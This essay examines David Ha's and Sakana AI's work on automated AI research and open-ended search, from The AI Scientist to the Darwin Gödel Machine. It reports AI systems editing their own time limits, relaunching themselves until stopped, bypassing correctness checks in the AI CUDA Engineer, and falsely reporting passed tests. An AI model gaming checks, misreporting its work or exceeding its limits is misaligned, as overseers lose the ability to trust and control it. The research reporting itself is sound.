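# David Ha on automating AI research and open-ended discovery

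## David Ha and what he means by automating AI research

David Ha, who posts online as hardmaru, is co-founder and chief executive of Sakana AI, an AI research company in Tokyo. Since 2024 he has argued that AI systems can do AI research themselves, from the first idea to the finished paper, and that they should explore without a fixed goal, as evolution does.

According to Contrary Research's *Sakana AI*, Ha studied engineering science at the University of Toronto and then spent eight years at Goldman Sachs in Japan, where he became co-head of Japanese interest-rate trading. In Lux Capital's *How an anonymous blog during the neural network winter*, a podcast from February 2024, he recalled spending his lunch breaks in a library above the trading floor, reading about machine learning and evolution and posting experiments on an anonymous blog. People at Google liked the blog and urged its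 unknown author to apply. He joined Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research group, in 2016 and stayed with Google for six and a half years. His best-known paper of that period is "World Models" (2018), written with the neural-network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an agent learns a simulation of its surroundings and then learns to act inside it. Ha founded Sakana AI with Llion Jones and Ren Ito in 2023, he said at a company symposium in October 2026 (transcribed in Sakana AI, 2026).

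Ha has explained his views in talks like that one and in interviews, such as one with the podcast Eye on AI. Readers tend to credit him with other statements that came partly or entirely from others. He co-wrote the main papers, Sakana AI publishes announcements in its own name, and his colleagues give their own talks.

### Whole projects, single tasks and self-improvement

For Ha and his colleagues, automated research is research in which AI does the whole cycle: idea, experiment, analysis, paper and review. Scientists have used AI for single steps for decades. The University of British Columbia's news item *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) contrasts automated research with programs that predict protein structures or analyse medical images. With those programs, a person chooses the question and decides what the answer means. A chatbot that writes the code for a scientist's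 experiment doesn't count as automated research either, however good the code is.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is different from automating research. It means AI improving the way AI is made, so that each improvement helps produce the next. A system can automate research completely without improving itself. Suppose it writes a paper on a better way to train small image generators, and nobody uses the finding to change the language model that wrote the paper. The system will be no more capable when it writes its next paper. The two ideas are easy to confuse in Ha's case because his company, Sakana AI, chose to automate machine learning research, where a good enough result could in principle be used to improve the system. Sakana AI does want that, and in 2026 it opened a separate RSI Lab to pursue it.

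### The claim of August 2024

In August 2024 Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist, which it called the first comprehensive system for fully automatic scientific discovery. The company claimed that foundation models (large models trained on broad data for many uses, such as the language models behind chatbots) could now run the entire research cycle in machine learning. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024), the accompanying paper, contrasted this with earlier automation, which had searched for better settings, network designs or algorithms within a space that people had defined by hand. Ha was one of the paper's three equal advisers, alongside Jakob Foerster of Oxford and Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia.

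The company says two earlier projects led it there. One was evolutionary model merging, where merging means combining the weights of existing models into a new model without training one from scratch. Hobbyists had been doing this by intuition, and Ha admired them for it. In the Lux Capital interview, he described someone blending two image generators at random, which made no sense but produced results that looked very good. Sakana's researchers instead chose the combination with an evolutionary search, which tries many combinations and creates new ones from the best.

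The other was LLM-Squared, which Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* lists among the forerunners of its present work. Here a language model invented training objectives for other language models. An objective is the formula that training tries to minimise, so it fixes what a model learns to do. The formulas in question served preference optimisation, the stage of training that teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. The language model proposed a formula as code, the researchers' program trained a model with it and measured the result, and the score went into the prompt for the next proposal. One of the winners, DiscoPOP, was competitive with the best formulas that people had designed. (Ha is not among the authors of that paper. Chris Lu and Robert Lange, who went on to build The AI Scientist, are.)

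In LLM-Squared, people still chose the research question (how to find a better objective) and the measure for judging answers. The AI Scientist was meant to generate the question as well.

### How the first version works

Each run starts from a human-written template containing code for a small, working experiment, some plotting code and an empty conference paper. Lu and colleagues prepared three templates: one on diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into data (here, two-dimensional shapes), one on a small language model trained on texts such as Shakespeare, and one on "grokking", in which some networks start to generalise long after memorising their training data. They also supplied one or two simple seed ideas.

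The language model then proposes a research idea, which must be a new and interesting addition to an archive of earlier ideas that the model is given. Each entry in the archive has a description, an experiment plan, and the model's own scores out of ten for the idea's interestingness, novelty and feasibility.

The system then checks whether each idea is new. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that resemble published work too closely. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model that wrote the best papers, 146 of 154 ideas passed across the three templates. The model judged its own ideas, so this figure is weak evidence that they were new.

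The system uses Aider, an open-source coding assistant, for its experiments. Aider plans up to five experiments, edits the template's code and runs it. If the code crashes or takes too long, the system sends the error message back to Aider, which gets up to four more attempts. After each experiment, Aider writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal and uses them to revise the plan.

The system writes the paper section by section from those notes and the plots. It runs up to twenty further rounds of literature search to fill in the related work, revises the text to cut repetition, and repairs the formatting code until the document compiles. An automated reviewer then scores the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and votes to accept or reject it. In 2024 the reviewer was GPT-4o, using the guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

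Finally, the idea and its review return to the archive, where they can inform the next proposal. This step makes the design open-ended, since there is no final goal at which the process would stop. Lu and colleagues left it out of the runs they reported. To save time, they generated all the ideas in a batch without waiting for reviews, and they noticed no drop in the average score. The 2024 results therefore contain no evidence that the system builds on its own findings, and the unchanged scores give no sign that the reviews would have helped it do so.

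### Fifteen dollars a paper

The most widely repeated figure was the price per paper, given as "less than $15" in the abstract and $10 to $15 in the body of the paper. Costs varied more than that between models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 turned its 154 ideas into 83 papers for about $750, or $9 each. GPT-4o's papers cost about $20 each because it often failed at the formatting code. Papers from DeepSeek Coder, an open model, cost roughly 33 cents each but often lacked whole sections. These are mostly fees for using the language models. A batch of fifty ideas also took about twelve hours on eight high-end graphics processors, a cost that Lu and colleagues treat as negligible because the tiny experiments barely used them. Larger experiments would raise the price per paper.

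The system's own reviewer gave the papers mediocre scores. Those written with Claude averaged between 3.4 and 4.1, depending on the template, and the best scored 6, about the average for an accepted NeurIPS paper. Lu and colleagues closely examined one of the better papers, on a diffusion model with two parallel branches. Its main numbers matched the experimental logs, but it named the wrong hardware and reported a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement. The researchers compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently without fully understanding why it works, and they advised readers not to take the papers at face value.

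Lu and colleagues also found that when experiments ran past the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the limit in the code instead of speeding up the experiment. In one run it wrote a script that kept relaunching itself until someone stepped in. They recommended running the system in a sealed-off environment.

### What the second version changed

The template was the most obvious form of human help, since a person had already picked the topic, found a suitable baseline and made the code work. The second version, from 2025, does not use a template. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes both versions. It appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, with Ha as one of three corresponding authors. According to its statement of contributions, Chris Lu and Cong Lu conceived the original ideas, Yutaro Yamada coded the core of the second version, and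 Ha gave overall guidance, technical advice and help with the writing, and oversaw public communication.

The new version starts with a written proposal, much like a paper's abstract, and writes its first code from scratch. It then runs experiments in four stages. It gets a basic prototype working, tunes the prototype's settings, carries out the main research plan, and finishes with ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what each contributes.

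Within each stage, a tree search replaces the old fixed sequence. Every node is one complete attempt, with a plan, a script, results and plots. If the script crashes, or if a model that can read images finds the plots unclear or misleading, the system marks the node as buggy. It then picks several nodes to extend at once. With a set probability it tries to repair a buggy node, and otherwise it tries to improve a working one, guided by a language model's assessment of which looks most promising. Some nodes only repeat an experiment with different random starting values, so the paper can report averages and spread. At the end of a stage, a language model chooses the best node, and the next stage grows from there. A whole project takes from several hours to more than fifteen.

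The first version tried one approach per idea and stopped if it failed. A tree search can go back and try another approach, and it can use extra computing power to explore more of them. The system still relies on some human input, since people name the general field and the prompt lists ten example datasets.

### The workshop test

Until then, the only judge had been another language model. In 2025 the team had human reviewers assess the second version's work at a workshop of ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, collects negative results and ideas that failed in instructive ways. The conference leadership, the workshop organisers and a research-ethics board at the University of British Columbia agreed to the experiment.

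The researchers gave the system the workshop's broad theme and let it generate ideas, experiments and manuscripts. At each stage they selected the most promising outputs by hand. They then picked three of the finished manuscripts based on whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code implemented the idea and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was correct. They changed nothing in the text or the code. The three were among the 43 papers the workshop reviewed. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing any paper that might be.

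One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold. The other two submissions scored below the threshold. Sakana AI reported that the successful paper outscored 55% of the human-authored papers. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the paper, which reported a negative result, if the team had not withdrawn it. The team had decided before the test to withdraw every submission, to avoid setting a precedent for publishing machine-written research before the field had rules for it.

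This shows that in 2025 a system of this kind could produce a workshop-level paper, with no human edits to its content, that wary reviewers rated above the acceptance threshold. Nobody had shown that before. The experiment was also well designed, with blinding, consent and a withdrawal decided in advance.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. If three papers each had a 70% chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time, and two or more would get in 78% of the time. One acceptance in three is therefore slightly below what three ordinary submissions would achieve, though with so few papers the result fits a wide range of true abilities. Lu and colleagues say that the system cannot meet the workshop standard consistently. Their own researchers also reviewed the three papers and concluded that one deserved a place at a workshop and none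 at the main conference.

The hand selection matters more than it may seem to. Lu and colleagues point out that the same three papers would have existed without it, just among others and at a higher total cost. True, but someone would still have had to find them. Telling a promising result from a broken one is a large part of what a researcher does, and here people did it, so the rate of one in three belongs to hand-picked papers and the system's average output would presumably have fared worse. (Lu and colleagues list underdeveloped ideas, wrong implementations and invented citations among its common failures.)

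The test also had no bearing on important discoveries, because workshop reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and interesting enough to discuss. Lu and colleagues leave open how far such systems can produce anything like the great conceptual leaps of science. Critics outside the company have been harsher about the papers. A third version of the system, in 2026, gave people a larger role again.

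### The automated reviewer and the rising scores

Human reviewers are slow, and three papers are too few to show a trend, so the *Nature* article relies on a rebuilt automated reviewer to show one. OpenAI's o4-mini model writes five independent reviews of a paper, then combines them as an area chair would, the senior reviewer who decides on papers for a conference.

Lu and colleagues compared the reviewer's verdicts with ICLR's decisions. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which may have been in o4-mini's training data, and a separate set from 2025, which could not have been. For the human baseline, they used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently judged the same submissions. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects, so a coin toss would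 score about 50%.

| | Human committee | Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The automated reviewer matches people on the headline measure, and Sakana AI called it as reliable as human reviewers. The results in the lower rows are less favorable. The human committees were strict, rejecting half of the papers their counterparts had accepted, while the automated reviewer is lenient and would accept about half of the papers the conference had rejected. The conference had accepted 44% of the papers in the 2025 set. By the rates in the table, a vote to accept from the automated reviewer raises the chance that the conference accepted a given paper only to about 56%. The comparison with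 people is approximate, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, because the two groups of papers came from different conferences.

A lenient automated reviewer can still rank papers, which is enough to show a trend. Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with a series of language models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and found that newer models wrote papers with higher scores. The models' release dates account for about half of the variation in scores. Using more computing power to let the tree search try more experiments per paper also raised the average score, by less than one point on a ten-point scale. The automated reviewer rated papers from the latest models tested, on average, close to the borderline for workshop acceptance.

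Sakana AI's announcement called this a "clear scaling law", which is generous. Scaling laws in machine learning relate a measured loss to measured quantities of data and computing power, closely enough to predict the next model's loss. Here the scores are plotted against dates, and the fitted line leaves half the scatter unexplained. The trend is real, and it does not include the much stronger models released since the article reached *Nature* in July 2025. But a language model, o4-mini, did all the grading. Newer models may write better science, but they may also have become better at writing what o4-mini rates highly, and the scores alone cannot separate the two.

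## Open-endedness: why Ha wants search without a fixed goal

In the tests so far, a grader chosen in advance decided which papers were good. Ha also wants search without a fixed goal, which researchers call open-ended. They usually describe open-endedness loosely, as the endless production of new and interesting things.

### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, made the idea exact. Their definition needs a system that produces a sequence of artifacts (programs, images, strategies) and an observer who tries to predict them. Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing only the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

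- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). If the observer stops learning at any point, something still harder to predict always lies further on.
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T). Seeing more of the history makes artifact T easier to predict.

Random noise fails the first condition, novelty. In an endless run of fair coin tosses, the observer soon learns that heads and tails are equally likely, and from then on no toss is harder to predict than any other. Hughes and colleagues make the same point with television static, and add a variant in which someone keeps switching to an arbitrary new channel of noise. This variant stays novel, but the observer can't learn because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

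A solved game also runs out of novelty. Someone who watches better and better programs play noughts and crosses learns a lot at first, but once they understand perfect play, no later program can surprise them. In Go, by contrast, DeepMind's AlphaGo kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier ones, so Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended, though only within one game.

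Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse would find a series of aircraft designs new but could not learn from it, while an engineering student would find it both new and instructive. Somebody still has to judge what is interesting, and the observer does this by choosing how to measure error.

Ordinary optimisation is simpler: it has one score and is finished when the score stops rising. Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity, which he published in 1990, comes closer to open-endedness. One network learns to predict what will happen, another chooses actions, and the second network's reward is the first one's error. That is a motive built into an agent, whereas open-endedness is a property of what a process turns out over time. A curious agent can lack it. If the reward is raw error, an agent could watch static for ever, because the error never falls to zero. (At Sakana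 AI's symposium in October 2026, Schmidhuber described the reward as going to experiments from which the predictor can still learn something, which would rule out static.)

### Stepping stones nobody can plan

The case against goals comes mainly from the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, who wrote *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) with Joel Lehman. They argue that the stepping stones to a great discovery rarely look like the discovery, so a search that keeps only what resembles its goal discards them. The book is among those mentioned in Infinite Loops' *David Ha — AI & Evolution* (2023), an interview Ha gave some months before Sakana AI existed.

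Stanley's central example is Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016. Visitors chose a picture they liked from a set of variations, and the site bred the next set from it. They could publish the result for others to continue. Nobody set a target, yet faces, animals and vehicles appeared. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces one line of published pictures from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, though someone who wanted a car would be unlikely to start by selecting faces.

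Other researchers later took pictures that visitors had found and used them as targets for an evolutionary search. The search failed to reach them, though rewarding variety helped. But gradient descent worked well once the researchers had fixed the network's structure. This is the standard way of training neural networks, and it adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. So having a goal doesn't hinder every method when researchers already have an example of what they want. Stanley's argument is stronger when they don't have one, which is usually the case in research.

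### Ha's argument from evolution

Ha's case for open-endedness starts from the fact that evolution made its discoveries without a target. In his February 2026 interview with Eye on A.I., he argued for letting AI evolve instead of only building bigger models. Evolution shows that such a search can succeed, but it took billions of years and enormous populations, so it doesn't show that the search can succeed with modest resources. Ha's colleague Robert Lange says the difference now is that language models supply far better mutations than chance does.

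The interview also covered why gradient descent gets stuck and how diversity and the choice of parents affect innovation. In the usual picture of a landscape where lower ground means smaller error, gradient descent moves downhill and stops in the first valley, even if a deeper one lies behind the next ridge. A population spread across many valleys has more places to continue from. An archive, like the one The AI Scientist uses for its ideas, also keeps mediocre solutions that may later lead to a good one.

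Ha has also long seen constraints as useful. In TWIML AI's *The Benefit of Bottlenecks in Evolving Artificial Intelligence with David Ha*, he proposed that the bottlenecks that shaped living things could also help in training neural networks. At the October 2026 symposium, he said more generally that he believes intelligence emerges from constraints, because evolution "selects for doing more with less".

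His example was a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to walk. Ha limited the robot's size and energy use, and the search produced a small, insect-like walker. Without the limits, it produced a giant robot with no brain that fell over towards the exit.

This is a good argument for constraints but a weak one for doing without a goal. The robot had a fixed goal, and the giant version met it. Ha needed the limits because reaching the exit was a bad description of walking. Constraints are still compatible with search without a goal, because they only rule out some candidates, whereas a goal ranks them all. Natural selection is closer to a constraint, since an organism has to survive and reproduce but no rule fixes how. In 2014, Lisa Soros and Stanley made a minimal requirement of this kind one of their conditions for open-ended evolution, but the hard part is choosing the requirement.

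### A test of variety: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia built the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. Ha did not co-author the paper on it. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. A practical AI system cannot produce such proofs, so the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes its code first and then tests the change.

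The system evolves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the Python code that gives it tools and a way of working. The model never changes. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files.

Each round starts by picking a parent from the archive. An agent that solves a fraction α of its test tasks, and already has n children that can edit code, gets the weight

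w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor in the weight rises steeply with the agent's score, and the second falls with every child. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05, while a childless agent that solves only a fifth gets 0.047. The search therefore keeps selecting weak agents that have no children yet.

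Another model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log from a task the parent failed. It writes a software feature request for one general improvement, and the parent implements it in its own code to produce the child.

Testing happens in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, each child first gets ten tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets fifty more. A child that solves over 40% of these sixty and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to two hundred. Any child that can still edit code enters the archive, however low its score, and about half of the children qualified.

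After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the fifty tasks used in the search. The rise on the full benchmark was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%, as one would expect, because the search had selected the agent for its score on those fifty tasks. Among other changes, the system had gained finer editing tools and had started making several attempts and choosing the best.

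Some of the improvement carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent. With the same model, the agent evolved on Polyglot solved 36.8% of Polyglot tasks, barely more than the starting agent's 35.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
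|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Self-modification clearly helped. When the starting agent did all the rewriting, the gains soon tapered off. The version without an archive made almost no progress, because one bad rewrite handicapped everything after it. But that is a weak opponent, since any programmer would go back to the last good version. The version that always builds on the best agent is a fairer one, and against it the full system's lead shrinks to about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot. That is roughly what keeping weaker ancestors was worth. The final SWE-bench agent's own line of descent includes two agents that scored below their parents, and a search that always picked the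 best would have built on neither. (The full system's SWE-bench score comes from a single two-week run. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.)

This supports Ha on variety, but less so on goals, because the system pursues a fixed goal and a benchmark score influences every choice of parent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a truly open-ended process would not tie improvement to a single objective, and suggest letting the tasks evolve as well. They also left the rules for choosing parents outside the system's control. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the system's successors, guides its search by how productive whole branches of descendants are. Hyperagents, another later project, allows even the procedure for modifying agents to be modified, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*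 (2026).

### Agents without a task

A purer test would have no benchmark at all. Sakana AI's researchers, working with colleagues at MIT and New York University, got close to one in 2026 by rebuilding Picbreeder and replacing the visitors with vision-language models, which can interpret images as well as text. (Ha is not an author of this paper either.)

Every picture comes from a small neural network that turns the position of a point into a colour. An agent begins a session by choosing a picture from a sample of 100 in the shared archive, or by starting from scratch. It looks at fifteen variants, selects one or more as parents, and gets the next fifteen. After twenty generations it publishes one picture with a title. Separate instances of the model rate the published pictures, and the ratings affect which ones later agents see. The prompts don't include a target. The researchers did six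 runs of 2,000 sessions for each setting, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Earle and colleagues measured how closely the pictures matched 1,824 common objects, how varied the pictures looked, and how varied their meanings were, using model-written captions to judge meaning. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Who chose the pictures | Match to common objects | Visual variety | Variety of meaning |
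|---|---|---|---|
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| AI agents | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| AI agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The ordinary agents made recognisable pictures, but with hardly more variety than random choice produced. They published dozens of near-copies of the same fox and fishbone shapes and kept returning to the same parents. Replacing a quarter of their selections with random ones increased the variety. Letting them remember one previous step also helped, but with ten steps of memory, several runs filled up with soda cans seen from above.

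Personalities helped most. Another model wrote 1,000 character traits, such as a search for the dry red of terracotta, and each session drew one at random. The variety of meaning then reached the human level. But 10 to 20% of the images in those archives were uninterpretable patterns, mostly grey, which almost never appeared in other settings. Earle and colleagues liken them to adversarial images, which cause a model to misinterpret them. The match with people is partly suspect, because these patterns would count as variety if the captioning model described them in many different ways.

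Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) reports that people were better than the agents at recognising a lucky accident, refining it and then making a larger leap. The agents often noticed something interesting but got stuck on it. More encouragingly, a skull image that the agents evolved changed more smoothly when the researchers disturbed its network than one made by gradient descent, though the human-bred skull was still better organised. Stronger models have appeared since, but newer models are not necessarily better at this, as Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

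### Searches that beat the judge

The grey patterns are a mild case of the main difficulty with Ha's approach. A search that tries thousands of candidates tends to find flaws in its judge, and encouraging variety may make this worse, because some of the unusual candidates will score well by exploiting those flaws. Raising a score without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking, and Ha's falling giant is a harmless example of it.

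A more embarrassing case came in February 2025 with Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, the small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, the company claimed that the system could make the training of certain AI models up to 100 times faster. One of the people on X who tried it measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, blamed a bug in the code.

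Sakana AI issued a correction, which the web page *AI CUDA Engineer* quotes under the date 22 February. The company wrote that the system had found a way to cheat and, in a number of cases, had avoided the check that its programs gave correct results. Sakana AI credited outside readers with finding this. Ha then discussed the error in an interview with the Japanese press, which the company's blog lists under a headline about the chief executive's account of jumping the gun and of AI's cheating. The haste matters as much as the cheating, because a hundredfold gain is a reason to suspect the measurement, and outsiders found the fault within days of the announcement. The company later published a follow-up about building a sturdier benchmark.

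Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a similar problem, in which agents reported passing tests they had never run. The researchers then had the system try to fix this problem and scored its attempts. Many of its solutions worked, but some versions earned a perfect score without fixing it. The researchers caught this because the archive records every change.

In October 2026 Sebastian Risi, who works on world models at Sakana AI, described a stricter arrangement for the company's self-improvement research. To be accepted, a change must meet a fixed set of criteria. Its gains must recur across evaluations, have statistical support and extend to tasks kept out of the search. These criteria should catch lucky runs and tricks that work only on particular tasks, but they might miss a fault like the one in the AI CUDA Engineer, because a hole in the checking code can produce the same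 false gain every time, even on new tasks.

A search without a fixed goal still needs a way to decide which candidates are interesting enough to keep, and it can exploit that criterion too. Evolution had an advantage here because it selects for survival, which an organism can't fake.

### "Hyperparameter tuning on steroids"

Lange, a senior author of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, said at the Sakana AI symposium that many of today's automated research systems are "a bit like hyperparameter tuning on steroids". Hyperparameters are settings, such as the size of each training step, that researchers adjust by trial and error. Lange granted that the systems can also rewrite code, but said the range of ideas they explore doesn't match how people do research. According to the summary of his March 2026 interview in Machine Learning Street Talk's *When AI Discovers The Next Transformer* (2026), current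 systems are good at solving the problems they are given but struggle to formulate problems.

This partly supports Ha's view, because Lange blames the narrowness on optimizing for benchmarks and wants more open-ended research. But the Picbreeder agents had no benchmark to optimize for and still repeated themselves, so at least part of the narrowness must come from the models that choose the next step. Lange plausibly explains this by saying that about 80% of his own scientific work is trial and error that never reaches a paper, and that language models see very little of such work in training. If he is right, removing the goal will not be enough. The models will also have to learn from failed attempts, or people will have to keep deciding which accidental results are worth pursuing.

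## What is left for human researchers

Ha expects the part of research left to people to be deciding what is worth pursuing. He has described this only briefly, so Sakana's projects are a better guide to what people still do.

### Moving up a level

When Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist in August 2024, it envisioned a scientific system run by AI, with machine researchers, reviewers and "entire conferences". It said this would not diminish the role of human scientists, which would change and "move up the food chain". The company didn't specify what work the new role would involve.

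In a conversation with Schmidhuber at Sakana AI's symposium in October 2026, Ha said he would probably fail the interview at any AI company today, including his own, according to the company's edited transcript. Three years earlier, Sakana had looked for interns who could come up with ideas, implement experiments and collect results. Ha said an AI agent can now do that, so the company expects interns to think like professors. He said scientists now have to think like meta-scientists, and meta-scientists like meta-meta-scientists.

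Ha didn't define "meta-scientist", but the term probably means someone who directs a group of agents as a professor directs a group of students, by choosing the questions, setting the standard for an answer and judging the results.

Ha still places people one level above the machines, as the company did in 2024, but the company was making a forecast then and Ha was describing whom it hires now. The tone has also changed. In 2024 the company expected scientists to be promoted, whereas Ha said that the entry requirements have gone up and that he might not meet them himself. He didn't repeat the forecast of conferences run by AI. Neither statement covers how many scientists will remain. Each of them could have a more senior role even if there were far fewer of them, and Takuya Akiba, Sakana's chief scientist, said at the same event that his team values talent density over headcount.

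### What Ha means by vision

If agents have reached the level of an intern, they may also reach the level of a professor, and people can't keep moving up forever. Ha seemed to recognize this when he joked that it was turtles all the way down. He expects what he calls vision to last. His example was Nintendo, which he said never chased the best hardware and succeeded by sticking to its aim of making fun games. He said people with a vision of their own can use technology to achieve it as the technology improves.

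Vision in this sense means wanting something, and greater ability doesn't determine what to want. This makes vision a more lasting human contribution than any skill. It also fits Ha's preference for search without a fixed goal, because "make fun games" rules out a great deal without specifying a game.

But Nintendo only shows that a company can do well by choosing an unusual aim, not that a human has to choose it, and The AI Scientist has proposed its own research ideas since 2024. Ha could better argue that research should serve people's aims, so people should have the final say even if a machine could choose well. That would still leave most researchers with a problem, because a few people can set the vision for a large organisation and the rest carry it out, which is the kind of work Ha says agents now do.

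### An outside test of the first version

The 2024 system left people with much more to do than its announcement suggested. For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran it on problems from their own field, recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. They examined its ideas, code, experiments and finished papers.

Coding errors caused 42% of the experiments to fail, and some of the others gave misleading results. The system also mislabeled established techniques as new, including micro-batching, the standard practice of feeding training data to a network in small portions. Its papers cited a median of five works, most of them old, and some of the papers contained invented numbers.

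Beel and colleagues compared the quality of the system's manuscripts to a rushed undergraduate paper. They were nonetheless impressed that a full manuscript cost only $6 to $15 and took about three and a half hours of human work, and they called the system a leap forward in research automation.

These findings all concern a 2024 system running on 2024 models. The findings on coding failures are surely out of date, because agents now write far better code. The finding on novelty may be less dated, because even a system that codes well can search for similar papers and miss an old idea under a different name.

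### The Agentic Scientist

The third version came out in October 2026. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can run alone or work with people. Ha and his four co-authors built it partly because fully autonomous agents explore too narrow a range of ideas.

A project can start from a researcher's short written brief. Agents turn the brief into a starting program and a second program that scores each attempt. They can add a final test on data not used in the search. Several workers then explore in parallel and share what they learn.

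Each cycle of work has two agents. The first reads the results so far and writes a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, a plan, and a rubric of conditions the experiment must satisfy. It cannot run experiments. The second agent carries out the plan and supplies evidence for each item in the rubric. Setting the standards before the results arrive makes it harder to redefine success afterwards. This protection is incomplete, because the second agent builds next on any program that works correctly and gets a higher score, even if it didn't pass the whole rubric.

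After the search, agents compare the winning program with simpler alternatives and remove its new components one at a time. A writing agent drafts the paper and links every claim to its source in the results, and an auditing agent looks for overstated claims.

The researchers used a development version of the system to study error diffusion, an older training method inspired by the brain. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to an error. Error diffusion instead broadcasts an error signal to the whole network. Earlier work had shown it only on problems with two possible answers. People chose this topic, the benchmarks and the first rubrics. One rubric item stopped the system from using backpropagation indirectly.

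The Agentic Scientist found a way to handle more than two classes. Its networks then recognised handwritten digits with 96.7% accuracy and sorted small photographs into ten categories with 61.7%. People prepared environments with simulated robots and a computer game and moved the best version to them, and the system adapted the method. The adapted method did about as well as standard methods on several robot tasks, but its results were less consistent on a humanoid robot and the game.

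The researchers then checked that the code tested the stated hypotheses, that the tables matched its output, and that every cited work existed and supported the claim attached to it. They removed several citations that failed this test and added missing ones, including the original work on error diffusion, which survives only on an archived web page. They also changed the draft's claim that the new method significantly exceeded backpropagation to say that it was "on par".

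People kept nearly nine-tenths of the system's draft in the submission and added 664 words. They added another 1,329 words after the reviews, so they may have written up to two-fifths of the final text.

ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a talk. The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject. The second version had passed review only at a workshop, not a conference, but nobody had edited the text in that test. The ALIFE acceptance is evidence about a team of people with a tool. It is one paper, and no similar team did the same project without the tool, so it can't show how much the tool contributed.

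The project supports part of what Ha said about interns. Agents proposed ideas, implemented them and collected results, while people chose the question and set the standards, as a professor would. But people also prepared test environments and checked references, which in many laboratories is the most junior person's job.

### Working alone, and what the rubrics missed

The Agentic Scientist did some projects without help once people had set the task. In one, it received a paper and code for a method that turns a document into a small set of extra weights for a language model, so that the model can answer questions without rereading the document. The method splits long documents into chunks and produces weights for each, but combining them made the model mix up facts. The system tried redesigning the network and changing its training, with little success. Then it used the question to choose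 which chunk's weights to apply. This and two smaller changes raised accuracy on a synthetic test to 98.0%, from at most 51.7% for the approaches that ignored the question. The system diagnosed the method's fault as well as improving its score, but people had chosen the problem and the measure.

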